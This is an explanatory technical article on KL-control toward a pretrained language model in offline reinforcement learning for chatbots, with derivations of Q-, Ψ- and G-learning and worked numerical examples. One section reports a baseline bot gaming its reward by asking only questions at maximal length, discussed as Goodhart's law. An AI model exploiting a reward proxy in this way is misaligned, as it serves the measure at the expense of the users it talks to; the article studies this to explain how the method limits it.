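# KL-control toward a pretrained language model in offline reinforcement learning for dialogue

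## Training a chatbot by reinforcement learning from saved conversations

KL-control toward a pretrained language model is a way to train a text-generating system by reinforcement learning, which uses numerical rewards instead of correct answers. To keep the system close to ordinary language, training subtracts from the expected reward a penalty that grows as the system's word choices depart from those of a language model already trained on human text. In 2019 and 2020, a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the method to chatbots. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes bots that learned from a fixed set of recorded chats, with rewards calculated from how the human partners had reacted. People who talked to the finished bots rated them above bots trained by other methods on the same chats,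 but below the language model from which all the bots had started.

### A reply as a series of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, roughly a word or a punctuation mark, and the vocabulary in the MIT work has 20,000 tokens. Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every token. The program draws one according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the reply ends. The bots could write at most 30 tokens per reply and used only the latest five utterances as context.

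The model behind the saved conversations, a recurrent neural network called VHRED, was trained on film dialogue and a Reddit forum for casual conversation. This kind of training teaches a model only to predict what a human would write next, regardless of how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) describes the familiar tendency of such models to answer "I don't know" to almost anything, because the phrase is common in the training text and fits most contexts, even though it discourages further conversation.

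Reinforcement learning takes the consequences of a reply into account by treating the chat as a decision problem called a Markov decision process. The state, s, is the conversation so far, including the half-finished reply. The action, a, is the next token. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each possible next token in that state, so a language model is already a policy. The environment, which responds to the policy's actions, is the person talking to the chatbot.

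Suppose a user types "I passed my exam!" The bot picks "well", and the next state is the same conversation with "well" added. It then picks "done", which is added in the same way. These steps are deterministic, but the user's answer to the completed reply is uncertain. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), the group's first account of the work, places that answer in the state that follows the bot's last token. The program calculates the reward, r, from the answer.

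With 20,000 possible tokens at each of 30 positions, there are about 10^129 possible full-length replies. Li and colleagues had treated a whole utterance as one action, which makes the set of actions infinite. Choosing one token at a time limits each decision to 20,000 actions. A network can estimate the value of all of them at once, though a typical game benchmark has only eight or so. But a person reacts to the whole reply, so training has to divide the credit or blame for that reaction among the separate tokens.

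### Values, updates and the target network

The policy is trained to collect as much reward as possible over the conversation, with later reward counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. Jaques and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for dialogue, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.25 if it arrives two tokens later and about 0.001 if it arrives ten tokens later. This discounting is steep compared with the 0.99 they used in experiments on simple control tasks, and it makes the exact token at which a reward arrives matter a good deal.

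The Q-value of a token is the expected discounted future reward of choosing that token in that state and following the policy from there on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and E stands for the average over what may happen. Anyone who had the correct Q-values of the best possible policy could simply pick the token with the highest one at every step. Q-learning estimates those values from experience, by means of the Bellman equation:

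Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and a′ ranges over the tokens available there. A token's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next token. Each recorded step yields one update. Suppose the current estimate for a token is 0.10, its immediate reward is 0, the best estimate in the next state is 0.60, and the discount factor is 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, so the update moves the estimate toward 0.30. Over many updates, information about the user's reaction is carried back from the end of a reply to its first words.

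No table could hold an entry for every conversation, so a neural network, the Q-network, produces the estimates. Because the same network also produces the targets for those estimates, every update shifts the targets too. The usual remedy is to compute the targets with a target network, a second copy of the Q-network that changes slowly. In the dialogue work, each training step moved this copy 0.5% of the way toward the Q-network. If the Q-network had stopped changing, the copy would have needed about 140 steps to close half the gap. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, caution that approximating the estimates with a neural network breaks the assumptions behind the proofs that Q-learning converges, although large networks tend to converge in practice.

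### Learning without new conversations

In standard reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the learner observes the result and adjusts the policy, and the new policy acts again. Q-learning is an off-policy method, so it can also learn from steps that another policy took. Each update needs only a state, a token, a reward and the next state. Most off-policy systems still collect new experience as they learn. In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, the algorithm must find the best policy it can from a fixed set of recorded steps, without trying any actions itself.

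The dialogue bots learned from saved conversations between people and more than 40 dialogue models that the MIT group had put online. The models differed in architecture and training. The conversations contained 46,061 pairs of user input and bot response.

Researchers train chatbots on saved conversations partly because live training takes up people's time. A conversational agent has to succeed with real people, so each trial of a half-trained policy requires a person to talk to it, and Levine and colleagues judge that this may be prohibitively expensive at the scale that training needs. Saved conversations can also be reused. The MIT group could think of a new reward, compute it across the stored conversations and train a bot on it in about 30 minutes on a single graphics card. With live training, every candidate reward would have required another round of conversations.

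The other reason is safety, since a bot that learns from the public as it talks can learn whatever people teach it. Jaques and colleagues cite a newspaper report on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it had begun, within 24 hours, to praise Hitler and make sexual remarks. They conclude that a bot meant to learn from people should learn offline, so that its makers can test it before release.

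Saved conversations can still contain abuse, since people type the same things to a bot that is only recording as to one that learns during the chat. The group therefore removed profanities, one-character responses and invalid inputs, which left 45,179 pairs. Offline training allows time to clean the data and try out the resulting bot. Although the learning algorithm used only saved conversations, the researchers chatted with the candidate bots to choose among saved versions of each one and among reward settings.

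### What the records leave open

Saved conversations record how users responded to the old bots' replies. A better bot has to give different replies, and the records don't show what users would have typed in response. Levine and colleagues therefore describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions.

The saved conversations cover only a small fraction of the possible token choices. The cleaned data contain fewer than 1.4 million token choices (45,179 replies of at most 30 tokens), and each shows the outcome for one token out of 20,000. Few conversations coincide beyond the opening words, so in most states the other 19,999 tokens have no recorded outcome. The Q-network still estimates their values, and wrong estimates can't be corrected without new conversations. This is extrapolation error, and Q-learning is especially prone to it because the Bellman update uses the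 highest estimate.

Errors also lead to further errors. The tutorial illustrates this with a result on imitation learning, in which the learner is told the right action in every recorded state but still errs at a rate ε in similar states. Over H steps, the best available guarantee on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε when the data are fixed, but only with Hε when the learner can ask for the right action in the states it reaches itself. With an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, those terms are 9 and 0.3. One wrong step can take the policy into a state unlike any in the data, where the 1% rate no longer applies and the policy can keep making mistakes until the sequence ends. These figures are worst-case bounds, and a chatbot trained on rewards faces a harder problem in one respect, because it isn't told the right token even in the recorded states.

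The records also lack a clear measure of what makes a conversation good. A game has a score, and a shop's chatbot has sales to count, but open-ended chat has neither. Jaques and colleagues describe detecting a person's satisfaction with a conversation as an unsolved problem. They computed about 30 candidate signals, including laughter and the sentiment of the user's reply, and kept those that agreed with users' votes on single responses. At the end of the paper, they still list what to optimise as an open question. A doubtful reward is more dangerous when data is missing, because training favours the replies with the highest estimated reward. Users may never have received those replies, and they might not endorse the measure used to score them.

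### Measuring distance from a language model

A pretrained language model can give a detailed estimate of which tokens a person might plausibly write next, which the saved conversations and the reward both lack. The MIT group kept a frozen copy of the model for this purpose. The copy's probability for each next token, p(a|s), is the prior, and KL-control penalises the policy for moving away from it.

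The measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single choice of token it is

D_KL[π ‖ p] = Σ π(a|s) · ( log π(a|s) − log p(a|s) )

with the sum taken over all tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a vocabulary of only two tokens, "fine" and "haha". The prior gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A policy trained on a reward for amusement gives them 0.5 each. The divergence of the policy from the prior is

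0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

The order of the two distributions matters. Measured in the opposite direction, from the policy to the prior, the divergence for the same pair is 0.37. In the order that KL-control uses, the penalty is large for tokens that the prior makes improbable. If "haha" had a prior probability of 0.001, the same policy's divergence would be 2.76 nats, and it would rise without limit as that probability approached zero. The penalty for dropping a token is much smaller. A policy that always wrote "fine" and never "haha" would have a divergence of only 0.11 nats from the original prior. KL-control therefore penalizes implausible language far more than monotonous language, which is relevant to the bots' tendency to repeat themselves.

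The expected divergences of the tokens in a reply add up. At 0.51 nats per token, a 20-token reply diverges from the prior by about 10 nats, so a policy that departs moderately from the prior at every token ends up far from it over the whole reply.

### From hand-written rewards to recorded reactions

Researchers developed the parts of the method over about four years. In 2016, Li and colleagues trained a neural dialogue model with hand-written rewards. The formula lowered a reply's reward if the reply was likely to draw one of eight stock dull answers or resembled the same speaker's previous turn, and raised it if the reply cohered with the preceding conversation. During training, two simulated agents talked to each other with no people involved, and the model learned by policy gradients, a technique that adjusts the policy directly without estimating Q-values.

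Human judges preferred the resulting five-turn conversations to the initial model's in 72% of cases and preferred the initial model's in 12%. For single replies the figures were 40% and 36%, so the gain was almost entirely in how conversations developed. The researchers acknowledged the limits of a hand-written formula and said that the system would ideally receive real rewards from humans. They had also decided against Q-learning because, they argued, Q-values can differ by orders of magnitude from a pretrained language model's outputs, which makes the model's weights a poor starting point for a Q-network. The MIT group later started its Q-networks from such weights anyway.

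Jaques, Gu and colleagues introduced KL-control to this line of work in *Sequence Tutor*, first posted in November 2016 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017. Earlier work, including that of Li and colleagues, had used the pretrained model only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrote. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy as the prior throughout training, because they did not trust hand-written rewards or the data to define the task completely. They tested the idea on melodies and on molecules written as strings of characters, where a program can compute the reward without a human partner.

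The June 2019 preprint applied the penalty to dialogue and introduced the two features that distinguish the chatbot work, which are training on a fixed set of saved conversations and inferring rewards from people's reactions. The revised version, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2020), added control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems. The catalogue ML Anthology lists that version under the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations, but the entry doesn't include a reviewers' decision. Later in 2020, the work appeared at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, as *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. This version moved the control tasks to an appendix and made the conversations with people the main subject.

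## Why Q-learning overestimates when it cannot explore

Each Q-learning update relies on the highest of the 20,000 estimates for the next token. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the highest is likely to be one that is too high. A learner could discover many of these mistakes by trying out its choices, but one that has only saved conversations cannot do this, and each update passes the mistakes back to earlier tokens.

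### The highest of many noisy estimates

Suppose that all 20,000 tokens have a true value of 0 in some state, so the state's true value is also 0. Suppose also that the Q-network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 20,000 such errors is about 4.0 on average, so the update uses about 4.0 as the state's value. This overestimate is called maximisation bias, and it grows with the number of actions. The same errors would produce a bias of 0.6 with two actions and 1.4 with the eight actions of a typical game.

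*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that inaccurate value estimates can lead to overestimation, whether the errors come from random noise or another source. DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, substantially overestimated values in some Atari games.

A target network doesn't remove the bias. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* describes it as a standard way to reduce overestimation, but in the paper's update, the target network both selects the best next token and estimates its value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) traces DQN's bias to this double role. Double Q-learning splits the two roles between separate sets of estimates. In the example above, the token that ranks highest in one set because of a lucky error has an average error of 0 in the other, so the state's value is correct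 on average. Double DQN, a simpler variant, uses the Q-network to select the action and the target network to evaluate it. This reduces the bias only partly, because the target network is a delayed copy of the Q-network and shares many of its errors.

### How errors accumulate

The inflated value of a state enters the target for the token before it. Suppose that the estimates in the next state are already too high by b on average, and that fresh errors of the same size arise at every step. The highest estimate is then too high by b + 4.0, and discounting multiplies this by γ. The bias stops growing when

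b = γ(b + 4.0), which gives b = 4.0γ / (1 − γ)

At the discount factor of 0.5 that the MIT group used for dialogue, the bias b is 4. At 0.99 it is about 400, although every token has a true value of 0. The bias also builds up more slowly at the higher discount factor. Starting from zero, it reaches 2, 3 and 3.5 in the first three rounds of updates at 0.5, whereas at 0.99 it is about 250 after 100 rounds and still rising. The build-up continues past the end of a reply, because the update for the last token uses the estimates for the first token of the bot's next reply.

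The example is heavily simplified. A real Q-network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so their errors are correlated, and an error common to all tokens doesn't affect which one ranks highest. With a correlation of 0.75 between errors, the expected maximum would fall from 4.0 to 2.0. Tokens also differ in true value, and if only ten were serious candidates, the expected maximum would be about 1.5 with independent errors. However, the example keeps the errors at a fixed size, while a neural network's errors may grow with its estimates, which would increase the bias. The figures of 4 and 400 show how strongly the discount factor affects the bias, but they don't predict its size in an actual chatbot.

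Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, derive a more general limit, without assuming anything about the distribution of the errors. They write ζ for the total error of an estimate, its distance from the correct value under the best policy. The new error δ is the amount by which the network misses its current target. After k rounds of updates,

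ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′) ]

The total error is therefore at most the new error plus the discounted largest error at the next step. If the new error never exceeds δ, the total settles at or below δ/(1 − γ), which is 2δ at a discount factor of 0.5 and 100δ at 0.99. However, training directly reduces the new error only for actions in the data, while the maximum on the right-hand side covers all actions. Updating one estimate from other estimates is called bootstrapping, and Kumar and colleagues call the error that accumulates this way bootstrapping error.

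### Why the same optimism helps a learner that can explore

A bot that learns as it chats might give the token "banana" a value of 4.0 in a state where the true value is 0. The bot writes "banana", the user is puzzled, and the reward is 0. The next update lowers the estimate, and the bot tries another overrated token that now has the highest value. Overestimation leads the bot to test the tokens it has the least data on, and the tests improve its estimates.

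Researchers call this strategy optimism in the face of uncertainty, and some algorithms use it deliberately. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) note in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that errors about unfamiliar actions can therefore be useful when a learner gathers its own data. However, users still receive the bad replies, and DQN's results on Atari suggest that live experience doesn't always fully correct the estimates.

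An offline learner can't write "banana" and see the reaction, so the word's estimated value can stay at 4.0 and keep raising the values of the tokens that lead to it. According to Levine and colleagues, such errors build up with each round of training and can make the final policy arbitrarily bad.

The tutorial also attributes the errors to the actions that the Q-network evaluates. During training, the states all come from the records, because the next state s′ always belongs to a recorded step. But the next action a′ can be any of the 20,000 tokens, and usually only one of them has a recorded outcome. Suppose the network's estimate for the recorded token is exactly right, at 1, while the other tokens have a true value of 0 and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. About 3,200 of them would then appear better than the recorded token, even though it is the best.

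### Extrapolation error

The term extrapolation error comes from Fujimoto and colleagues. The error affects training when an update relies on the estimated value of a next-state action that is missing from the data. It differs from maximisation bias. Extrapolation can make estimates too low or too high, but taking the maximum selects the high ones, so together they cause persistent overestimation.

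Missing data are the most obvious cause of overestimation, and the paper names two others. First, if an action can have several outcomes, a small data set may misrepresent how likely each one is. In dialogue, this applies only to the user's answer. Second, training weights each recorded step by how often it occurs in the data, so the network may fit common steps well but be inaccurate for the steps the new policy would take.

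The error has limited consequences if a table stores the values, because the initial value of an unrecorded action never changes. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on such a table finds the best policy for an altered problem, in which any unrecorded action ends the episode and gives its initial value as reward. A neural network shares weights across actions, so updates can raise the estimates for unrecorded actions together with the estimates that depend on them.

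A small example in the paper shows that good data do not prevent the problem. There are two states and two actions, and the only reward is 1 for choosing action 1 in the first state. The data consist of two steps by an ideal player, who chooses action 1 in the first state and action 0 in the second. A method that estimates each action's value from recorded uses of that action has only one example of each, so it gives an action the same value in both states. With a discount factor of 0.5, action 1 gets 1.33 and action 0 gets 0.67, so the method chooses action 1 in both states. It cannot learn from the data that action 1 earns nothing in the second state, because the ideal player never chose it there.

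### Experiments with fixed data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an algorithm called DDPG. The robot's actions are continuous, so a program cannot list them all and pick the one with the highest estimated value. DDPG instead trains a policy network to output actions that the Q-network assigns high values. The researchers trained agents on three datasets of a million steps each and repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

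The "final buffer" data came from an agent trained with a lot of random noise in its actions, so that the data would cover a wide range of situations. In the "concurrent" experiment, two agents learned at the same time from the same data, but only one controlled the robot. The "imitation" data came from a fully trained expert. To check the value estimates, the researchers sampled 100 recorded state-action pairs, let the current policy continue from each until the episode ended, and calculated the discounted reward it collected.

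In all three experiments, the agent that learned without acting did much worse than the agent that produced the data. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the gap appeared in every trial. The acting agent's value estimates were stable, while the other agent's diverged. When the agent that learned without acting was trained on the expert's data, it soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, its estimates rose rapidly, and it failed to learn the task.

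Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a different algorithm, SAC, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The trained policy's actual returns were negative, while its estimated values were so large that the researchers plotted their logarithms. Adding more expert data did not close the gap, which suggests that ordinary overfitting was not the cause. The additional data mostly repeats the expert's choices and gives little information about other actions.

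They also traced the errors through a small grid where an agent had to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left. The recorded policy mostly led to the bottom-right. Ordinary Q-learning spread large errors from the rarely visited parts of the grid to the well-recorded ones. Evaluating only the recorded policy reduced this spread, but that policy led to the wrong corner. Limiting the update to actions with enough data was a better compromise. Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning also restricts the choice of actions.

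If missing actions cause the failure, learning from random behaviour should be easier, because random behaviour includes every action. Consistent with this, Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary off-policy learning often did well on random data and failed on expert data. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG could learn two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 random steps.

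Atari games are a closer comparison to a chatbot than these robots are, because both the games and the chatbot involve choosing from a list, of actions or of tokens. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), existing algorithms trained on data from a single policy scored below that policy and below a DQN agent that played the games itself. The most successful algorithms had stable value estimates. Learning from logged data can still work. Levine and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice improved it considerably.

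The discount factor also limits the comparison. Fujimoto and colleagues used 0.99, at which errors can propagate back through hundreds of steps. At 0.5, errors are less likely to grow out of control, but an error a few tokens ahead can still change which token ranks highest. The saved conversations also came from many models and were more varied than a single expert's data.

### Wrong values and wrong rewards

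A bot can score well in training and converse badly for two reasons. The Q-network's values may be wrong because they overestimate the reward that a reply will earn. Or the values may be accurate, but the reward itself is flawed because it measures something other than good conversation.

Batch Q, the MIT group's baseline without a KL penalty, appears to have suffered from both an exploitable reward and overestimated Q-values. When rewarded for asking questions, it asked nothing but questions and made its replies as long as possible. Jaques and colleagues describe this as exploiting the reward, and accurate Q-values would have encouraged it too. They attribute the bot's implausible phrases, such as "where did you say to me?", to missing data. But a garbled question may still earn the reward for asking questions, so we cannot tell from the text alone how much each fault contributed.

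One way to distinguish wrong Q-values from a wrong reward function is to let the bot talk to people and compare the reward it collects with the Q-network's estimates. If the reward falls far short of the estimates, the Q-values are wrong. The reward function is wrong if the estimates are accurate but people still dislike the conversation.

Overestimation in Q-learning is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The proxy here is the estimated Q-value, and the target is the reward that a token will actually bring. Suppose that true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that each estimate adds an independent error of the same size. The estimates are right on average across all tokens, but among 20,000 tokens, the one with the highest estimate has an estimated value of about 5.7 and a true value of about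 2.8. If the errors are three times as large, its estimated value rises to about 12.7 and its true value falls to about 1.3. Picking the highest estimate still beats picking at random, but it also selects for error, especially where scarce data make the errors larger.

Goodhart's law also applies to the reward, which is a proxy for what people want from a conversation. More exploration would improve the Q-value estimates, but it wouldn't make the reward a better proxy. A bot that could try out its replies would learn which ones earn the reward for questions and get better at earning it, whether or not people wanted those questions.

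## The KL-regularised objective and the learning rules derived from it

A policy that stays close to a language model cannot follow an inflated Q-value or a flawed reward very far. KL-control builds this restraint into the training objective. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues state the objective for a whole sequence of tokens, τ:

L(q) = E[r(τ)]/c − D_KL[q(τ) ‖ p(τ)]

Here r(τ) is the sequence's total reward, q(τ) is the probability that the new policy generates the sequence, and p(τ) is the probability that the prior generates it. The average E is over sequences that the new policy generates.

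The constant c determines how much the expected reward must rise to justify one more nat of divergence from the prior. With c = 2, for example, it must rise by more than 2. As c grows, the best policy approaches the prior, and as c approaches zero, it approaches the policy that maximises reward alone. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving c, so a value of c is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

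### From whole sequences to single tokens

The bot chooses one token at a time, so training needs an objective for single tokens. A policy's probability of writing a sequence is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The divergence is the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ), so it splits into one difference per token:

L = E[ Σ ( r(s, a)/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s) ) ]

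The sum runs over the tokens of the sequence. The term r/c is the task reward on the scale that c sets.

The term log p(a|s) rewards plausible language. It is −0.1 for a token with a prior probability of 0.9 and −6.9 for one with 0.001. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* gives another reason to include it in offline training: the saved conversations are more likely to cover tokens that the prior makes probable.

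The term −log π(a|s) rewards variety. Its average over the policy's own choices is the policy's entropy, which is 0 if the policy always picks the same token and 0.69 if it picks evenly between two. The same paper justifies the term on the grounds that dialogue models tend to collapse into a few repeated replies.

If the policy is identical to the prior, log p and −log π cancel at every token, and only the reward remains. A departure from the prior improves the objective only if the reward it adds, divided by c, exceeds the divergence it adds. The bot doesn't choose the user's answers, so their probabilities are the same whether the policy or the prior generates the bot's tokens, and they cancel too.

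### The best policy and its value

Let V(s) be the expected sum of all these terms from state s onward. The Ψ-function is the value of choosing a particular token in that state:

Ψ(s, a) = r(s, a)/c + log p(a|s) + V(s′)

It omits −log π for the token itself, because that term depends on how likely the policy was to choose the token and not on what the token leads to. The term returns when we average over the policy's choices to get the value of the state:

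V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · ( Ψ(s, a) − log π(a|s) )

If the Ψ-values are fixed, we can find the policy that makes V(s) as large as possible. Call the sum of exp(Ψ(s, a)) over all tokens Z, and define a candidate policy π* by

π*(a|s) = exp(Ψ(s, a)) / Z

This conversion of scores into probabilities is the softmax, which language models also use to produce their token probabilities. Taking logarithms gives Ψ = log π* + log Z. Substituting this into the formula for V(s) gives

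V(s) = log Z − D_KL[π ‖ π*]

The divergence is lowest, at zero, when π equals π*. The candidate π* is therefore the best policy, and the value of the state under it is log Z. Putting that value into the definition of Ψ yields the Bellman equation for KL-control:

Ψ(s, a) = r(s, a)/c + log p(a|s) + log Σ exp(Ψ(s′, a′))

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens a′. Ordinary Q-learning has the maximum over next tokens where this equation has a log-sum-exp. The replacement is the soft backup, and because every token contributes to it, the value of the next state depends less on a single inflated estimate.

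As a check, if the reward r is 0 everywhere, Ψ = log p solves the equation, because the prior's probabilities sum to 1 and log 1 = 0. The best policy is then the prior.

The log prior can also stay outside the estimate. Writing Ψ = log p + G and cancelling log p on both sides gives

G(s, a) = r(s, a)/c + log Σ p(a′|s′) · exp(G(s′, a′))

π*(a|s) = p(a|s) · exp(G(s, a)) / Σ p(b|s) · exp(G(s, b))

The G-function measures how much the policy should raise or lower a token's probability relative to the prior. If one token's G is 0.69 higher than another's, the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's is twice as large under the policy as under the prior.

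### One choice among three words

Suppose a bot has one word left to write, so no later values matter. The prior gives "okay" a probability of 0.6, "great" 0.3 and "haha" 0.1, and the rewards for the three words are 0, 1 and 2.

| Word | Prior | Reward | Ψ at c = 2 | Policy at c = 2 | Ψ at c = 0.5 | Policy at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| okay | 0.60 | 0 | −0.51 | 0.44 | −0.51 | 0.07 |
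| great | 0.30 | 1 | −0.70 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| haha | 0.10 | 2 | −1.30 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.66 |

For "haha" at c = 2, the reward term is 2/2 = 1 and the log prior is −2.30, so Ψ is −1.30 and its exponential is 0.27. The exponentials for all three words add up to 1.37, and 0.27/1.37 is 0.20.

At c = 2, "haha" doubles its probability but "okay" remains the most likely word. At c = 0.5, the bot says "haha" about two times in three. The expected reward is 0.50 under the prior, 0.76 at c = 2 and 1.59 at c = 0.5, and the corresponding divergences from the prior are 0, 0.07 and 1.06 nats. The first 0.26 of extra reward therefore adds only 0.07 nats of divergence, while the next 0.83 adds about one nat. This is typical of KL-control: the further the policy is from the prior, the more divergence it takes to gain the same amount of reward.

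*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* mistakenly writes the optimal policy as exp(Ψ), without dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the table, the exponentials add up to 1.37 at c = 2 and 8.28 at c = 0.5, so they aren't probabilities. *Sequence Tutor* correctly uses a proportionality sign and describes the policy as a softmax layer on top of the Ψ-network. The notation error probably had no effect on the bots, because a program that samples through a softmax does the division anyway.

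### Three learning rules

Jaques and colleagues compared three ways to train a network with this objective. Each takes a step from stored experience, calculates a target using next-state values from a target network, and adjusts the trained network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and that target. The table omits the state from p(a|s) for brevity.

| Rule | Target | Policy |
|---|---|---|
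| Q-learning with a log-prior reward | r/c + log p(a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) | the token with the highest Q(s, a) |
| Ψ-learning | r/c + log p(a) + γ · log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′) | exp Ψ(s, a), normalised |
| G-learning | r/c + γ · log Σ p(a′) · exp G(s′, a′) | p(a) · exp G(s, a), normalised |

Q-learning with a log-prior reward is the simplest of these, since it only adds log p to the reward. Its objective lacks the entropy term, so the best policy always makes the same choice in the same state. In the three-word example, it would always write "okay" at c = 2 and "haha" at c = 0.5. Jaques and colleagues considered this unsuitable for generating sequences and sampled from a softmax over the Q-values after training.

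Sampling in this way restores variety but does not recover the KL-control policy. Suppose there is no reward or discounting, and the prior gives "well" and "thanks" a probability of 0.5 each at the start of a reply. After "well" it always continues with "done", while after "thanks" it has ten equally likely continuations. Ψ-learning leaves the two openings at 0.5 each. The log-prior rule adds log 0.1 to the value of "thanks" for its best continuation, so the softmax gives "well" a probability of 0.91. Even at a discount factor of 0.5, "well" gets 0.76. The rule thus favours openings with predictable continuations, even without a reward for them.

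Ψ-learning and G-learning lead to the same policy if both networks learn their functions exactly. But a Ψ-network has to reproduce the log prior as well as learn from the reward, while a G-network learns only the adjustment to the prior. The program must therefore run the prior alongside the G-network for every token it generates.

The starting weights also suit Ψ-learning better than G-learning. Jaques and colleagues initialised the networks with the weights of the pretrained model, whose outputs are log-probabilities up to a constant for each state. In Ψ-learning, the policy is the softmax of these outputs, so it starts equal to the prior. In G-learning, the exponentiated outputs are multiplied by the prior again, so the initial policy is proportional to the square of the prior. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, would become about 0.99 and 0.01. A G-network would start at the prior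 if its outputs were all initially zero.

### The discount factor

The discount factor γ in these targets does not follow from the objective L. Jaques and colleagues derive the Bellman equation without discounting and then add γ in the training loss. In the 2019 dialogue paper, γ is also missing from the KL-regularised objective and first appears in the equation for Ψ.

With γ below 1, the policy maximises a discounted sum, in which later rewards and later divergences count for less. The softmax is still optimal in each state for that sum, but the resulting policy no longer maximises L over whole sequences.

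If the current token earns a fixed reward r that arrives k tokens later, whatever the bot writes in between, the reward adds γᵏ · r/c to that token's G. At γ = 0.5, each token of delay has the same effect as doubling c. With r = 2 and c = 0.5, an immediate reward multiplies the token's odds by about 55. The factor falls to 2.7 after a delay of two tokens and to 1.13 after five. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long reply therefore barely moves the opening words away from the prior.

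### Origins in control theory

KL-control comes from research on controlling random systems. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, from the mid-2000s, Todorov studied a system that moves randomly between states and a controller that can change the probability of each move. The controller minimises the sum of a penalty for each state the system visits and the KL divergence between the altered and original probabilities. In the notation used here, the original probabilities are the prior.

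This choice of cost makes the problem much easier to solve. Ordinary Bellman equations contain a maximum (or, for costs, a minimum) and rarely have a closed-form solution. With the KL cost, the exponential of the value satisfies a linear equation, so repeated matrix multiplication finds the solution. Discounting makes the equation nonlinear by raising the next-state terms to a power, although Todorov observed that the repeated calculation still converged quickly.

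One of Todorov's examples illustrates the role of c. He calculated the lengths of shortest paths through a grid by starting from a random walk and assigning a fixed cost to every step before the goal. The calculated lengths also include the cost of steering the walk, so they were clearly too high when each step cost 1. When he raised the step cost to 50, they matched the true lengths after rounding down. This change is the same as dividing c by 50, which leaves the steering cost with little effect on the result.

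Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the idea to whole trajectories. In the notation of this section, their solution is

q*(τ) = p(τ) · exp(r(τ)/c) / Z

where Z is now a sum over all possible trajectories and log Z is the highest attainable value of L. Each sequence keeps its prior probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. If two sequences have the same reward, their relative probability doesn't change.

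This property preserves variety. In one of the paper's examples, the controller has to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring of four positions, one block at a time. The first block can go left or right equally well, and the optimal policy gives each direction the same probability. A policy that only maximised reward could always choose the same direction.

Learning is still needed because the sum Z usually has too many terms to compute exactly. Kappen and colleagues report that an exact calculation for four blocks, six positions and eleven time steps needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. An exact sum over all possible chatbot replies is infeasible. Ψ-learning approximates the sum one token at a time, with a network that has to generalise across states.

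### What the controller can't control

Todorov's solution also assumes that the controller can change the probability of every move. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, object that in most systems no policy can produce the transition probabilities the formula requires. For example, a robot can choose a motor command but cannot reduce the noise in its motors.

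Text generation fits this assumption unusually well. The assumption holds exactly within a reply or a melody, and in conversation it fails only when the user answers.

Suppose that c = 1 and the bot can either make a safe remark, which always earns a reward of 1, or tell a joke. The user laughs at the joke with probability 0.1, which earns a reward of 4, and otherwise the reward is 0. The joke's expected reward is 0.4, so the safe remark is better. If we apply the trajectory formula to the user's answers as well, the joke's value becomes log(0.9 + 0.1 · e⁴) = 1.85, and it appears better. Applying the formula this way assumes that the bot can make the laugh more likely by accepting a larger divergence penalty.

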